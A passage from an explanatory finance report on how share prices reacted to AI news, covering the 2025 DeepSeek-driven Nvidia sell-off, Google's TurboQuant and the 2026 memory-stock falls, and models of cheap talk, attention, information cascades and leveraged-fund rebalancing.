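The amount of unrelated selling does not appear in the formula. More of it makes checking more profitable, so more traders check, and the two effects cancel out. But that adjustment takes time, and few funds could find an expert on DeepSeek's training methods that Monday morning. In the short run, a rush of uninformed selling can push the price away from the value experts would estimate, and traders who have already checked the claim can profit. Anyone who bought at Monday's close had made 8.8 per cent by Tuesday evening, although a single day's gain could also be luck.

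### Cheap talk and credible signals

DeepSeek knew its own costs best, and it stood to gain if customers and recruits believed those costs were low. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing, whether or not it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a worker who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If a demanding job would suit Sally only if she is able, she tells the truth, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she always claims to be able, and the employer learns nothing.

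*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who wants to exaggerate, but only somewhat. Vague messages can then be believable, because the only available exaggerations are larger than the sender wants. Sally might credibly say that her ability is in the upper part of the range, but not exactly where.

DeepSeek would have wanted people to believe its costs were low whether or not they were. A lab that had spent $100 million would also have wanted people to believe it had spent $6 million. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that cheap talk conveys nothing when the sender always wants the same response. If DeepSeek had published only the dollar figure, investors would have had little reason to believe it.

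But someone may check a claim later and punish a lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this as a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Nearly every sender still exaggerates, listeners allow for it, and messages get closer to the truth as the penalty increases. DeepSeek had published enough detail for experts to estimate the computing that V3 needed, so a large lie risked exposure. Investors could therefore expect a roughly accurate figure, presented in a flattering way, and the $5.576 million fits that description.

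Releasing the weights was more convincing because anyone could then run the model and check its quality, which a lab with a poor model would be reluctant to allow. DeepSeek also gave up the chance to be the model's only seller. The release therefore made its claims about R1's quality credible, but not its claims about cost.

Kartik also describes models in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. If the conflict of interest is large, senders reveal everything, because listeners assume the worst about whatever they withhold. By that logic, DeepSeek's silence about R1's training cost was a bad sign. The cost turned out to be only $294,000, so an investor who reasoned this way would have been wrong.

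### Did DeepSeek's parent fund bet against Nvidia?

Liang Wenfeng controlled both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, so some people suspected that he had profited from the sell-off. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. On the Monday of the sell-off, a short position of about $33 million in Nvidia would have earned as much as DeepSeek said it had spent on V3's final training run.

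In *Money Stuff: OpenAI Doesn't Want AI*, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine (2025) described a hypothetical business plan in which a company builds a good, cheap AI model, shorts the companies that depend on expensive AI, and then announces the model. Bill Ackman, an American hedge-fund manager, speculated on social media that DeepSeek's affiliate had made a fortune with short-dated put options, which pay out if a share falls soon enough. Ackman thought this would be legal unless DeepSeek had lied about its costs. Levine agreed about American law but was less sure about other countries. He wrote that trading on a false claim would look like fraud.

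No direct evidence of such a bet has emerged. Levine had no reason to think Liang had made one, and considered it unlikely for a fund that trades by mathematical models. Deccan Herald's *Nvidia short bets rake in over $6 billion in profits* cites estimates by the data firm Ortex that short sellers made about $6.6 billion on Nvidia that day and more than $2 billion on Broadcom. It does not name High-Flyer among them. But American rules did not require funds to make their short positions public, so High-Flyer could have made such a bet without disclosing it.

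The circumstantial evidence is mixed. Baptista's *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek* reports that Liang held 55 per cent of High-Flyer and 99 per cent of its voting rights, and that the fund had an office in DeepSeek's building. He could easily have coordinated the fund and DeepSeek. But High-Flyer stopped using market-neutral strategies, which combine purchases with short positions, in 2024 and moved to buying shares only, according to Aigazine's *DeepSeek Founder's Hedge Fund Delivers 57% Returns* and FX Leaders' *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng's Hedge Fund Soars 57% in 2025*, neither of which is a strong source.

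The timing also counts against the suspicion. DeepSeek published V3's cost a month before the shares fell, and its R1 paper, released a week before the drop, left out the training cost. Someone planning to profit from a sudden fall would have had good reason to publicise R1's low cost.

### Analysts who called the fall overdone

By that Tuesday, analysts at several banks and brokers were defending Nvidia on different grounds. Some doubted that DeepSeek's claim meant what sellers thought. Stacy Rasgon of the broker Bernstein wrote that DeepSeek had not built "OpenAI for $5M". Tristan Gerra of Baird argued that DeepSeek had built on existing models, so its costs were "not remotely comparable" to those of a model built from scratch, Confino reported. Others pointed to Alexandr Wang's claim about secret chips, though Baptista noted that Wang gave no evidence for it.

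Most of the optimists made the Jevons argument, including the Japanese bank Mizuho and Ed Mills of Raymond James. Mills also thought cloud companies would earn back their spending sooner. Wccftech, however, reported that analysts at the same firm considered the news bad for large GPU clusters. Oppenheimer expected cloud companies to adopt DeepSeek's inference techniques if they worked. That supported the sellers' assumption that others would copy the method, so the outcome depended on demand.

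Bernstein also argued, as quoted in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, that even if DeepSeek had cut the cost of a given model tenfold, the cost of leading models was already rising by about that much every year. On that view, DeepSeek had set spending back by about a year. If growth in the earlier worked example starts a year late, the company loses 7 per cent of its value, less than half of Nvidia's fall on the Monday.

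Some analysts and investors disagreed. Sandeep Deshpande of JPMorgan wrote that the AI investment cycle "may be over-hyped", according to *Is Nvidia in Danger?* (2025). One professional investor in *Just How Serious Was the DeepSeek Selloff?* (Barron's) had become suspicious of the high multiples investors paid for Nvidia and expected the problem to last. US Tiger Research thought uncertainty would weigh on the shares until investors knew whether capital expenditure would keep growing in 2026.

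The analysts had verified no more than the sellers had, and their recommendations were also partly cheap talk. Kartik cites studies finding that brokers' analysts tend to inflate their recommendations when their firm underwrites the company's shares. Nearly all of those who followed Nvidia already recommended buying it, so another "buy" carried little information. According to Quartz, Atif Malik of Citi kept his target price at $175, which was 48 per cent above Monday's close. Bernstein's argument was more useful because investors could check it against what labs were spending. The rebuttals did not fully persuade the market. On 12 February, BNN Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was still more than 11 per cent below its January high.

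## Why prices moved a week after the release

Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January 2025, a month after DeepSeek published its cost figure for V3 and a week after it released R1. If prices reflected all available information, the fall should have come in December, or at the latest on the first trading day after R1's release. Investors may have learned something new in the few days before the fall, or the earlier news may have reached people who had missed it.

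### From V3 to the sell-off

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, along with the technical report that contained the cost figure. The table shows the events that followed and how Nvidia's shares closed.

| Date | Event | Nvidia's close |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 26 December | V3 and its report | $139.93 (−0.2%) |
| Monday 20 January | R1 | No trading |
| Tuesday 21 January | First trading day after R1 | $140.83 (+2.3%) |
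| Wednesday 22 January | First trading day after the Stargate announcement | $147.07 (+4.4%) |
| Thursday 23 January | | $147.22 (+0.1%) |
| Friday 24 January | Chatbot Arena ranks R1 third overall, and joint first after correcting for style | $142.62 (−3.1%) |
| Saturday 25 January | Jeffrey Emanuel's essay; Hong Kong team repeats R1's method on a small model | No trading |
| Sunday 26 January | DeepSeek's app reaches first place in Apple's American store | No trading |
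| Monday 27 January | Sell-off | $118.42 (−17.0%) |

Nvidia's shareholders showed little concern about V3. The shares fell 2.1 per cent the day after its release, when the whole American market fell, and then rose to a record close of $149.43 on 6 January. Their largest one-day fall between V3's release and the sell-off was 6.2 per cent on 7 January, after Jensen Huang's speech at the CES trade show.

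R1 did not frighten investors at first. It came out on a public holiday, so Americans could first trade on it on 21 January (Zhao 2025, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*). By the close on Thursday 23 January, Nvidia's shares were 7 per cent above their last close before R1, helped by the Stargate project, which promised Nvidia more orders. Nvidia's fall of 3.1 per cent on Friday, when the S&P 500 lost only 0.3 per cent, may have been the first reaction to DeepSeek, but the chip maker Texas Instruments had also published a weak forecast the evening before, which hurt other chip shares. Taboga dates the main price movement to between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses had begun to circulate.

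That week, people outside DeepSeek tried R1 and wrote about it. On Friday the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen, and on Sunday he called it AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge-fund analyst turned software entrepreneur, published a long essay, *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*, on the Saturday. He argued that Nvidia's high valuation assumed growth and margins that several developments threatened at once. Start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq were selling rival chips, Nvidia's biggest customers were designing their own, and new software was making it easier to leave Nvidia's CUDA programming platform. He added that DeepSeek had matched leading models with about a forty-fifth of the computing. Prominent investors shared the essay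 on social media over the weekend.

Nearly everything in the essay was already public, but combining technical papers with a share valuation can save a fund manager weeks of work. This lowers the cost of checking the information, and in Grossman and Stiglitz's model that cost keeps some information out of the price.

### Information and attention

A share price can move when new information changes what well-informed investors think the share is worth. It can also move without any new information when more investors take existing information into account, if those who already knew it are unable or unwilling to trade enough to correct the price.

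Suppose investors who have considered a claim value a share at $83, and those who have not value it at $100. If all investors trade in proportion to the gap between the price and their own valuation, the price settles at the average valuation. When investors with a tenth of the money have considered the claim, the share trades at $98.30. Once everyone has considered it, the price falls 16 per cent to $83, even though nobody has published anything new.

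In this example, attention corrects the price late, so the price should stay at $83. Attention can also push a price too far, and then the price should return. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) summarizes research that found such reversals. Tetlock (2007) found that pessimistic news coverage pushed share prices down and that they later recovered. Da and colleagues (2011) found that more Google searches predicted higher prices in the short term and a reversal in the long term.

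The second result doesn't fit Nvidia well, because attention raised prices in that case. The usual explanation is that private investors can buy any share they notice but can normally sell only shares they own. Attention could have lowered Nvidia's price because the news was bad and a great many investors already owned shares they could sell.

The form of the news may matter too. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Kargarzadeh et al., 2026) examined millions of news articles on about 3,000 American stocks and found that markets underreact to numbers and overreact to stories. DeepSeek had published a number in a technical report in December, and by late January newspapers were telling the story of a little-known Chinese company that had humbled Silicon Valley. The pattern is an average over many articles, so it makes a delayed reaction to DeepSeek less surprising but cannot establish why this one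 happened.

### EntreMed in 1998

The best-known example of a price moving on old news involves EntreMed, a small American biotechnology company. It was developing two drugs, Angiostatin and Endostatin, to kill tumours by cutting off their blood supply. On Sunday 3 May 1998 the New York Times reported on its front page that the drugs had worked strikingly well in mice.

EntreMed's shares closed at $12.06 on the Friday, opened at $85 on the Monday and closed that day at about $52, more than four times Friday's price. Yet the journal Nature had published the result in November 1997, and several newspapers, including the New York Times itself, had covered it then. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, EntreMed's chief financial officer, Nelson Campbell, agreed that there were no new scientific findings and said the New York Times article had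 simply made more people aware of the research.

Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, finance researchers at Columbia University, used the case in 2001 to separate the effect of attention from that of information. They compared the company's share price after two publications of essentially the same finding, one obscure and one prominent. The Nature paper raised the price by 28 per cent, to $15.25, and the front-page article raised it by about 330 per cent. Shares in other biotechnology companies also rose, although the article contained no news about them.

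EntreMed's shares closed above $30 in each of the following three weeks, although the price should soon have returned to about $12 if the excitement had been a passing mistake. In November 1998 the Wall Street Journal reported that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results. The shares fell by about a quarter in a day but were still worth about twice their price before the front-page story. Huberman and Regev concluded that public attention had raised the price permanently without any new information.

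Unlike the other publication, the front-page article quoted the Nobel laureate James Watson predicting that the scientist behind the drugs would cure cancer within two years. Watson later disputed the quotation. Investors could reasonably have treated the apparent endorsement as evidence, but it could hardly have justified quadrupling the company's value, let alone the opening price of $85.

### What investors could have learned by 27 January

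DeepSeek's case resembles EntreMed's in that nobody published anything new about V3's training cost between December and the sell-off. But during that time investors did learn other things, which were relevant to different parts of the argument for selling Nvidia.

R1's place on Chatbot Arena was independent evidence that the model was good. This made the cost figure more important to investors, because a cheap model threatens chip sales only if it is strong enough to replace expensive ones. The Hong Kong team's work made it more likely that other labs could copy the method. The app's popularity suggested that ordinary Americans would use a Chinese chatbot instead of ChatGPT, which might force OpenAI to charge less and leave it less money for computing.

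Most of this evidence was weak on whether cheaper AI would reduce chip sales, the question that mattered most for Nvidia. Apple's ranking reflects recent downloads, and the app was free, so its rank was little indication of what people would pay. If anything, serving millions of new users would take more accelerators.

If Friday's closing price already reflected everything public by then, the weekend's news also has to account for the whole fall. Suppose investors thought on Friday that there was a 10 per cent chance DeepSeek's methods would halve Nvidia's value. By the calculation in the previous section, a 17 per cent fall required evidence 6.6 times more likely to appear if chip demand was going to collapse than if it was not. The app could have reached first place and Emanuel's essay could have found readers in either case. The replication on a small model was more informative, but few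 people had noticed it by Monday.

Friday's price probably did not reflect everything that was public. Much of Monday's fall looks like a delayed reaction to V3's cost and R1's quality by investors who had not considered them together before. The sellers were not necessarily irrational, because a fund manager who first heard of DeepSeek on Sunday had learned something new, even if specialists had known about it since December. The delay suggests that the specialists either had not traded enough to move the price or had not thought the news was bad for Nvidia.

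The weekend also made the fall in prices look more abrupt than the spread of the news. American exchanges were closed while the essay circulated and the app climbed, so Monday's opening prices reflected two days of reactions at once.

Nvidia's shares recovered part of their loss on Tuesday, 28 January, which is still hard to explain if attention simply pushed the price down. Zhao's data on American Google searches for "DeepSeek" show a jump on the day of R1's release, a steady climb and a peak that Tuesday. By then, though, many people were searching because the shares had fallen.

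Zhao also studied American companies that might use generative AI, rather than chip makers, to see whether their gains reversed, as they would after a burst of pure excitement. Companies that had discussed generative AI in their earnings calls before R1 outperformed others and kept their lead over the following month. Investors' view of who would benefit from cheap AI therefore lasted longer than the headlines, at least for users of the technology.

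### How the news spread on Bluesky

Social media posts show in more detail who knew about DeepSeek and when. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) studied seventeen communities on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*. Six had formed around AI, including researchers, enthusiasts and opponents, and eleven around academic disciplines. For each, they recorded who followed whom and every post from 1 January to 1 March 2025 that contained "deepseek" or "deep seek".

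They wanted to know whether people began posting because of others in their community or because of news from outside it. They adapted a model of epidemics in which users can be susceptible, active or finished. In simplified form, the rate at which a user who has not yet posted starts to do so is

β × e + μ

where e is the number of accounts the user follows that are currently posting about DeepSeek, β is the influence of each one, and μ is the push from outside the community, such as newspapers. Huynh and colleagues estimated μ for 27 January from users who followed nobody then posting about DeepSeek, and compared it with a quiet period. They summarised spread within a community as

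R₀ = (β/γ) × λ

where γ is the rate at which active users stop and λ measures how well the community's network of followers can amplify a message. If R₀ is above 1, posts inside the community can set off a growing number of others. Below 1, the discussion dies out unless outside news keeps feeding it.

| Community | Users who posted | Outside push on 27 January, against a quiet period | R₀ at the peak |
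|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

The communities closest to AI, including AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, posted slightly more soon after R1 came out on 20 January. Posting in communities further from AI stayed mostly flat until 27 January. Economists, the community in the table most like investors, responded strongly to outside news but spread it little among themselves. AI researchers had the smallest jump, presumably because they were already mentioning DeepSeek.

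This pattern fits the idea that the wider public was late to learn of news that was already out. Specialists knew about DeepSeek a week earlier but did not spread the news widely to the other communities. The economists and sociologists began discussing it when it became a mainstream story.

But the study can't show that attention caused the selling. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as the date of the outside push partly because of the sell-off, and Nvidia's record loss gave people a reason to post. Activity in most communities peaked about a day and a half after the start of 27 January, when the share price had already fallen and partly recovered. Bluesky users are also a poor sample of the people who manage large funds. The early rise among AI specialists is more useful evidence because the crash could not have caused it.

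### What TurboQuant compresses

TurboQuant allows a cleaner test because Google's researchers described the method twice, almost a year apart. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues published the original paper in April 2025. Google described it again on its research blog on 24 March 2026, ahead of a conference, and shares in memory makers fell over the next two days.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. To choose the next token, it compares its current position with all the earlier ones, in both the user's request and its own answer. To avoid recalculating what it needs from the earlier tokens at every step, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each of its layers. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and it grows with the length of the conversation. Models usually store each number in 16 bits (zeros or ones).

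TurboQuant stores the numbers in fewer bits, which means rounding them. As Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026), in *TurboQuant*, explain, the method works in two stages:

1. It rotates each list of numbers at random, as if turning an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The rotation spreads the content evenly, so every number follows the same known distribution, whatever the text was about. The method can then round each number to one of a few values chosen in advance. Three bits allow eight such values.
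2. It spends one further bit per number on the rounding error. This removes a systematic bias that rounding would otherwise introduce into the model's comparisons between tokens.

The method needs no retraining. In *TurboQuant*, Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) proved that the first stage's average squared error is at most about 2.7 times the smallest that any method could guarantee for arbitrary data. Each extra bit cuts that error about fourfold, so a perfect method would save at most about 0.7 bits per number. Investors had little reason to expect a series of similar savings from better rounding, although methods that redesign the model itself can save more.

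### What the sixfold claim covers

TurboQuant's headline claim was a memory reduction of at least sixfold. In Google's post, that figure refers to the key-value cache, in tests where a model had to find one fact buried in a long text. Google also reports no loss of accuracy at 3 bits per number. Compared with 16 bits, that is a 5.3-fold saving, while a sixfold saving requires fewer than 2.7 bits.

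In the 2025 paper, Zandieh and colleagues were slightly more cautious. They reported compression "exceeding 5×", with no loss of quality at 3.5 bits (a 4.6-fold saving) and a slight loss at 2.5 bits (6.4-fold). On a set of long-text tasks, a small Llama model scored an average of 50.1 with either the full cache or 3.5 bits, and 49.4 with 2.5 bits. KIVI, an earlier compression method, matched the full cache with 5 bits, so TurboQuant used about 30 per cent less memory at equal quality.

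The saving also excludes the model's weights, which have to stay in memory however long the conversation is. Suppose an accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which the weights take 50 and the caches of current users take 30. Compressing the caches sixfold reduces them to 5 gigabytes, so total use falls to 55 gigabytes, a saving of 31 per cent compared with 83 per cent for the caches alone. An operator could also keep using all 80 gigabytes and serve six times as many conversations at once, which would leave the demand for memory unchanged.

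Much of the coverage left out these limits. In a Bloomberg story, *Google breakthrough spurs chip selloff despite analyst doubt*, Schussler described a sixfold cut in the memory needed to run large language models and a lower cost of training them. The method applies only to the cache, which training does not use in this way. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley, who was defending memory shares, wrote that TurboQuant made inference eight times faster. Google reported a speedup of "up to 8x" for one calculation, the comparison between tokens, when using a 4-bit cache instead of a 32-bit one.

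DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which was public well before TurboQuant, had already cut the cache about fourteenfold.

### Memory shares in March 2026

The cache sits mainly in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast chips mounted next to the accelerator. Its three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SanDisk and the Japanese company Kioxia make flash memory, which is slower and keeps data when the power is off. Seagate makes hard drives.

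Micron and SanDisk fell in New York on 25 March, the day after Google's post, and memory shares fell again on the 26th. The table gives the falls on the 26th from Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*, except for Kioxia's, which comes from Schussler. The American figures were taken during trading, so they may differ from the close.

| Company | Main product | Fall on 26 March |
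|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | Flash memory | 10.1% |
| Seagate | Hard drives | 8.3% |
| Micron | High-bandwidth and other memory | 7.2% |
| Kioxia | Flash memory | 6.4% |
| SK Hynix | High-bandwidth and other memory | More than 6% |
| Samsung | Memory, phones and much else | 4.7% |

Investors seem to have sold memory and storage shares as a group, without working out which companies would sell less because of a smaller cache. If they had, SK Hynix and Micron should have fallen most, but SanDisk and Seagate fell further. Some operators do move old caches to flash, which SanDisk makes, but Seagate's hard drives have almost nothing to do with the method.

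Shareholders in memory-chip makers had large gains to protect. Over the previous year, Samsung's shares had risen by almost 200 per cent and those of Micron and SK Hynix by more than 300 per cent. Kioxia's had risen by 700 per cent since the end of August. A shortage caused by AI data centres had driven up memory prices, so shareholders had become much more exposed to anything that might ease the shortage.

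This also weakens the comparison between April 2025 and March 2026. The paper contained the same method, but memory was less scarce then, and a saving would have mattered less to the makers' profits. Google's post added that the cache in Gemini, its own family of models, was a major application, which suggested that one of the largest buyers of memory might adopt the method. The conference's acceptance of the paper was a further, minor endorsement.

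Investors who had read the paper could have asked what it implied for Micron as memory became scarce during the winter, before Google published its post. The post contained little new evidence about how well the method worked, so publicity explains the timing of the fall better than new information does. The TurboQuant sell-off resembles the EntreMed case more closely than the DeepSeek sell-off does.

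### Other pressures and the recovery

Publicity for TurboQuant was only one of the pressures on memory shares that month. Kawa recounts in *Memory stocks forget TurboQuant and remember how to rally* that the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early March, and investors sold many recently popular shares. The whole American market fell sharply after 25 March, as news of Google's method was spreading. Bloomberg Law's *Micron Worries Pile Up Ahead of Rival’s $10 Billion US Listing* (2026) describes another worry, that SK Hynix's plan to sell shares in New York would give American investors an alternative to Micron.

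Samsung and SK Hynix lost 23 to 24 per cent over March, and the KOSPI, the main index of South Korean shares, lost more than 19 per cent, according to the financial website Parameter. The two companies make up a large part of the index, so it is a poor benchmark for them. But if they made up half of it, the other companies would still have lost about 15 per cent on average. The war probably caused most of the month's losses in Seoul.

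Many analysts doubted that the method would hurt memory makers:

- JPMorgan's trading desk thought investors might take profits on the news but saw no near-term threat to memory consumption, and cited the Jevons paradox.
- Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis said that using memory more efficiently could lead to more complex models, which would need more of it.
- Andrew Jackson of Ortus Advisors expected "little difference to demand given the extreme supply constraints".
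- Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that Google had been publishing similar methods for 18 months, while its capital expenditure was still twice as high as a year earlier.

Ben Barringer of the investment company Quilter Cheviot explained the timing differently. He said investors had already been looking for a reason to take profits, and in a nervous market even a small development could serve as one. This explanation does not require them to have misunderstood the method, since a shareholder with a gain of 300 per cent can sell on a doubtful story because it might worry others.

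The shares recovered within weeks. On 1 April Micron was up by nearly 12 per cent at one point. Financial News' *Memory stocks such as Micron surge* (2026) attributes the rally to hopes that the war was ending and to a growing view that fears over TurboQuant were overstated. Samsung rose by 13 per cent that day and SK Hynix by about 11 per cent. SK Hynix gained another 10 per cent on 8 April, after the United States and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire, according to Qin's *Asian Chip Stocks Rally on U.S.-Iran Cease-Fire*.

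SanDisk, which had fallen furthest on 26 March, reached a record high on 9 April. Benzinga's *SanDisk Stock Hits All-Time High As AI Memory Trade Regains Momentum* (2026) mentions a further cause, a newly launched fund that holds only memory shares and has to buy more whenever customers put money in. Kawa also found that every American memory and storage share he followed except Micron's had made up its losses since Google's post, on a day with little other news to explain the recovery.

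The quick recovery is consistent with publicity having pushed prices too low. It doesn't prove this, because the end of the fighting lifted the same shares that the war had depressed, and nobody can separate the two effects. Micron's sales are better evidence about the method itself. The Next Web (2026) reported that Micron's revenue from March to May, the first quarter to include Google's post, was $41.5 billion, while analysts had expected about $35.8 billion. AsiaOne's *Global chip stocks jump as blowout Micron results reignite AI rally* (2026) reported that Micron's shares reached a record of about $1,217 on 25 June, more than three times their price at the start of the year. Customers had committed $22 billion to secure future supplies. By 25 June, SK Hynix's shares cost more than three times as much as on 1 April.

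Memory shares have since fallen sharply again. By 27 November 2026, SanDisk's shares had lost 48 per cent in a month, even after rising 10 per cent that morning. *SanDisk Jumps 10% as Investors Return to Beaten-Down Memory Stocks* (Moadel, 2026) describes worries about the profitability and financing of AI data centres, along with forecasts that memory makers' growing capacity will catch up with demand in 2027.

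## Herding, forced selling and crowded positions

Attention can explain why many investors considered DeepSeek's costs on the same weekend. Once the selling had started, though, some people may have sold Nvidia because others were selling or because they were forced to. A share that falls because some large holders had to sell should recover after they finish, but one that falls because investors have lowered their forecasts has no particular reason to recover.

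### Four reasons to sell at the same time

Investors may be reacting to the same news. Each reads about DeepSeek, lowers their forecast of Nvidia's sales, and would have sold even without seeing others sell.

In an information cascade, investors treat other people's sales as evidence about a share's value. After enough sales, that evidence outweighs an investor's private information, so selling becomes rational even when that information is favorable.

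Professional managers may also copy their peers to protect their reputations. A manager who wrongly keeps Nvidia while everyone else sells looks less competent than one who wrongly sells with everyone else.

Forced sellers would rather keep their shares, but a lender's limit or a fund's own rules require them to sell after a fall.

Herding means trading because others trade. It includes information cascades and copying for reputation, but not forced selling or exits from crowded positions. All four look alike on a price chart and can happen on the same day.

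### A worked cascade

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who choose one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose but not why. The model covers any such choice, including a journal's decision on a paper that other journals have rejected, and is easy to apply to shares.

Suppose a share is worth $100 if DeepSeek's methods leave chip demand intact and $50 if they reduce it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The share trades at $75, and for now that price is fixed. Traders decide in turn whether to buy or sell. Each has a private signal, such as an engineer's opinion, that is right two times in three.

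1. The first trader gets a bad signal. The bad outcome is now two-thirds likely, so the share is worth $66.67 on average, and the trader sells.
2. The second trader infers the first signal from the sale. If the second signal is also bad, the bad outcome is 80 per cent likely and the trader sells. If it is good, the two signals cancel, the share is worth exactly $75, and the trader tosses a coin. Suppose the second trader sells.
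3. The third trader knows that the first signal was bad and that the second probably was. A second sale happens five times in six if the outcome is bad and four times in six if it is good, so the two sales together put the odds of the bad outcome at 2 × 5/4, or 2.5 to 1. A good signal halves the odds to 1.25 to 1. The bad outcome is still 56 per cent likely, the share is worth $72.22, and the trader sells.

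The third trader therefore sells regardless of their own signal. The fourth learns nothing from that sale, so they face the same odds and sell too, as does everyone after them.

Cascades start quickly in this model. With signals this accurate, 78 per cent of queues are in one after two traders and more than 99.9 per cent after ten. They are also often wrong. If p is the accuracy of the signals and the share is really worth $100, the probability of ending in a selling cascade is

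(2 − p)(1 − p)/(2 × (1 − p + p²))

For p = 2/3 this is 2/7, or 29 per cent. A trader who relied only on a private signal would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so a thousand traders in a queue do only slightly better than one. If they had pooled their signals, they would almost certainly have been right.

Cascades also break easily because they rest on little information. In the example, one piece of public good news as reliable as a private signal is enough to break the cascade, because a trader with a good signal would then put the chance of the bad outcome at 38 per cent and buy.

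### Why a moving price usually stops a cascade

The cascade depends on the price staying at $75 while people sell. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that price changes prevent herding when traders are uncertain only about how a piece of news affects a share's value.

In the example, the first sale reveals a bad signal, so the price drops to $66.67. A second trader with a good signal values the share at $75 and buys, while one with a bad signal values it at $60 and sells. If the second trader sells, the price drops to $60. A third trader with a good signal values the share at $66.67 and buys. The price already reflects what the earlier sales revealed, so a trader with a good signal always values the share above its price, however many people have sold.

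Avery and Zemsky found that herding can return when traders are uncertain about more things, such as whether anything has happened to the share's value at all. Dealers then adjust their quoted prices cautiously during a run of sales, because there may be no news behind it. Traders who know that something has happened learn more from the same sales, and they may follow the trend against their own signals. This need not distort the price much, since dealers give less weight to trades made in this way. But if dealers are also unsure how good the traders' information is, they can mistake sales by badly informed people for sales by experts, and the price can be seriously wrong for a while.

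Investors in Nvidia faced all of these uncertainties on 27 January 2025. They did not know whether DeepSeek had affected chip demand, whether cheaper AI would lower or raise it, or how many of the sellers understood the subject. These conditions made herding possible in theory, but they do not show that it happened.

*Herding in Financial Markets* (Palazzo, 2011) reviews two later models in which traders herd even though the price adjusts as they trade. In Park and Sabourian's model, traders herd when their information makes extreme outcomes seem more likely than moderate ones. The DeepSeek news fits this fairly well, since many people expected either a collapse in chip orders or a boom. In Dasgupta and Prat's model, the traders are managers who care about looking skilled as well as about profit. After enough sales, buying would make a manager look badly informed, so managers stop acting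 on their own information and the price never fully reflects it. A low price does not prevent this herding, because a manager who buys gets only part of the profit if right but may lose clients if wrong.

### Forced selling

An investor with $100 borrows another $100 and buys $200 of Nvidia shares. After a 17 per cent fall the shares are worth $166. The loan is still $100, so the investor's own money has shrunk to $66. If the lender allows a holding of at most twice the investor's own money, the limit is now $132, and the investor has to sell $34 of shares. That sale pushes the price down a little further, which may bring other borrowers to their limits.

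Ordinary American brokerage accounts allow a larger fall before a forced sale. The investor's own money must cover at least 25 per cent of the holding, so someone who had borrowed half the purchase price would reach that limit only after a fall of a third. Many brokers set stricter limits, but a one-day fall of 17 per cent would not have forced most people who had borrowed this much to sell.

Hedge funds often have tighter limits of their own. A fund may limit how much a position can typically gain or lose in a day, so if a share becomes twice as volatile, the fund has to halve its holding even if its managers still like the company. Risk limits can also lead a fund to sell after a share rises, because the position has grown too large. In 2026, hedge funds were selling chip shares while technology companies reached record highs. Vincent Lin, who analyses client trading at Goldman Sachs, thought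 this likely reflected such adjustments, according to the bank's *How hedge funds are trading semiconductor stocks*.

### How much a leveraged fund has to trade

Some exchange-traded funds promise a multiple of a share's daily return. A two-times Nvidia fund should gain 10 per cent on a day when Nvidia gains 5. These funds follow a fixed rule, so anyone can calculate what they have to trade. *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds* (Cheng and Madhavan, 2009) derives the amount.

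Let A be the fund's assets at the start of the day, L its multiple and r the day's return on the share. The fund's exposure is the value of the shares whose gains and losses it takes on. To deliver L times the return, it starts with an exposure of L × A. At the end of the day:

exposure = L × A × (1 + r)

assets = A × (1 + L × r)

exposure needed for tomorrow = L × A × (1 + L × r)

The fund has to trade the difference between the exposure it needs and the exposure it has:

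trade = L × A × (1 + L × r) − L × A × (1 + r) = L × (L − 1) × r × A

The fund buys if the result is positive and sells if it is negative. The table shows this calculation for a two-times fund with $5 billion when the share falls by 17 per cent.

| | Start of day | After the fall | After selling $1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $5.0 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Exposure | $10.0 billion | $8.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
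| Exposure ÷ assets | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Funds usually get their exposure through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays them the share's return on an agreed sum. The bank hedges by holding the shares, so when a fund reduces its swap, the bank sells some of them in the market.

Funds that bet against a share also have to sell when it falls, because the fall increases their assets and they then need a larger bet against the share. A fund that delivers the opposite of the daily return has L = −1, so L × (L − 1) is 2, the same as for a two-times fund. For a fund with L = −2 or L = 3, the factor is 6. Bullish and bearish funds therefore add to each other's trades instead of cancelling them.

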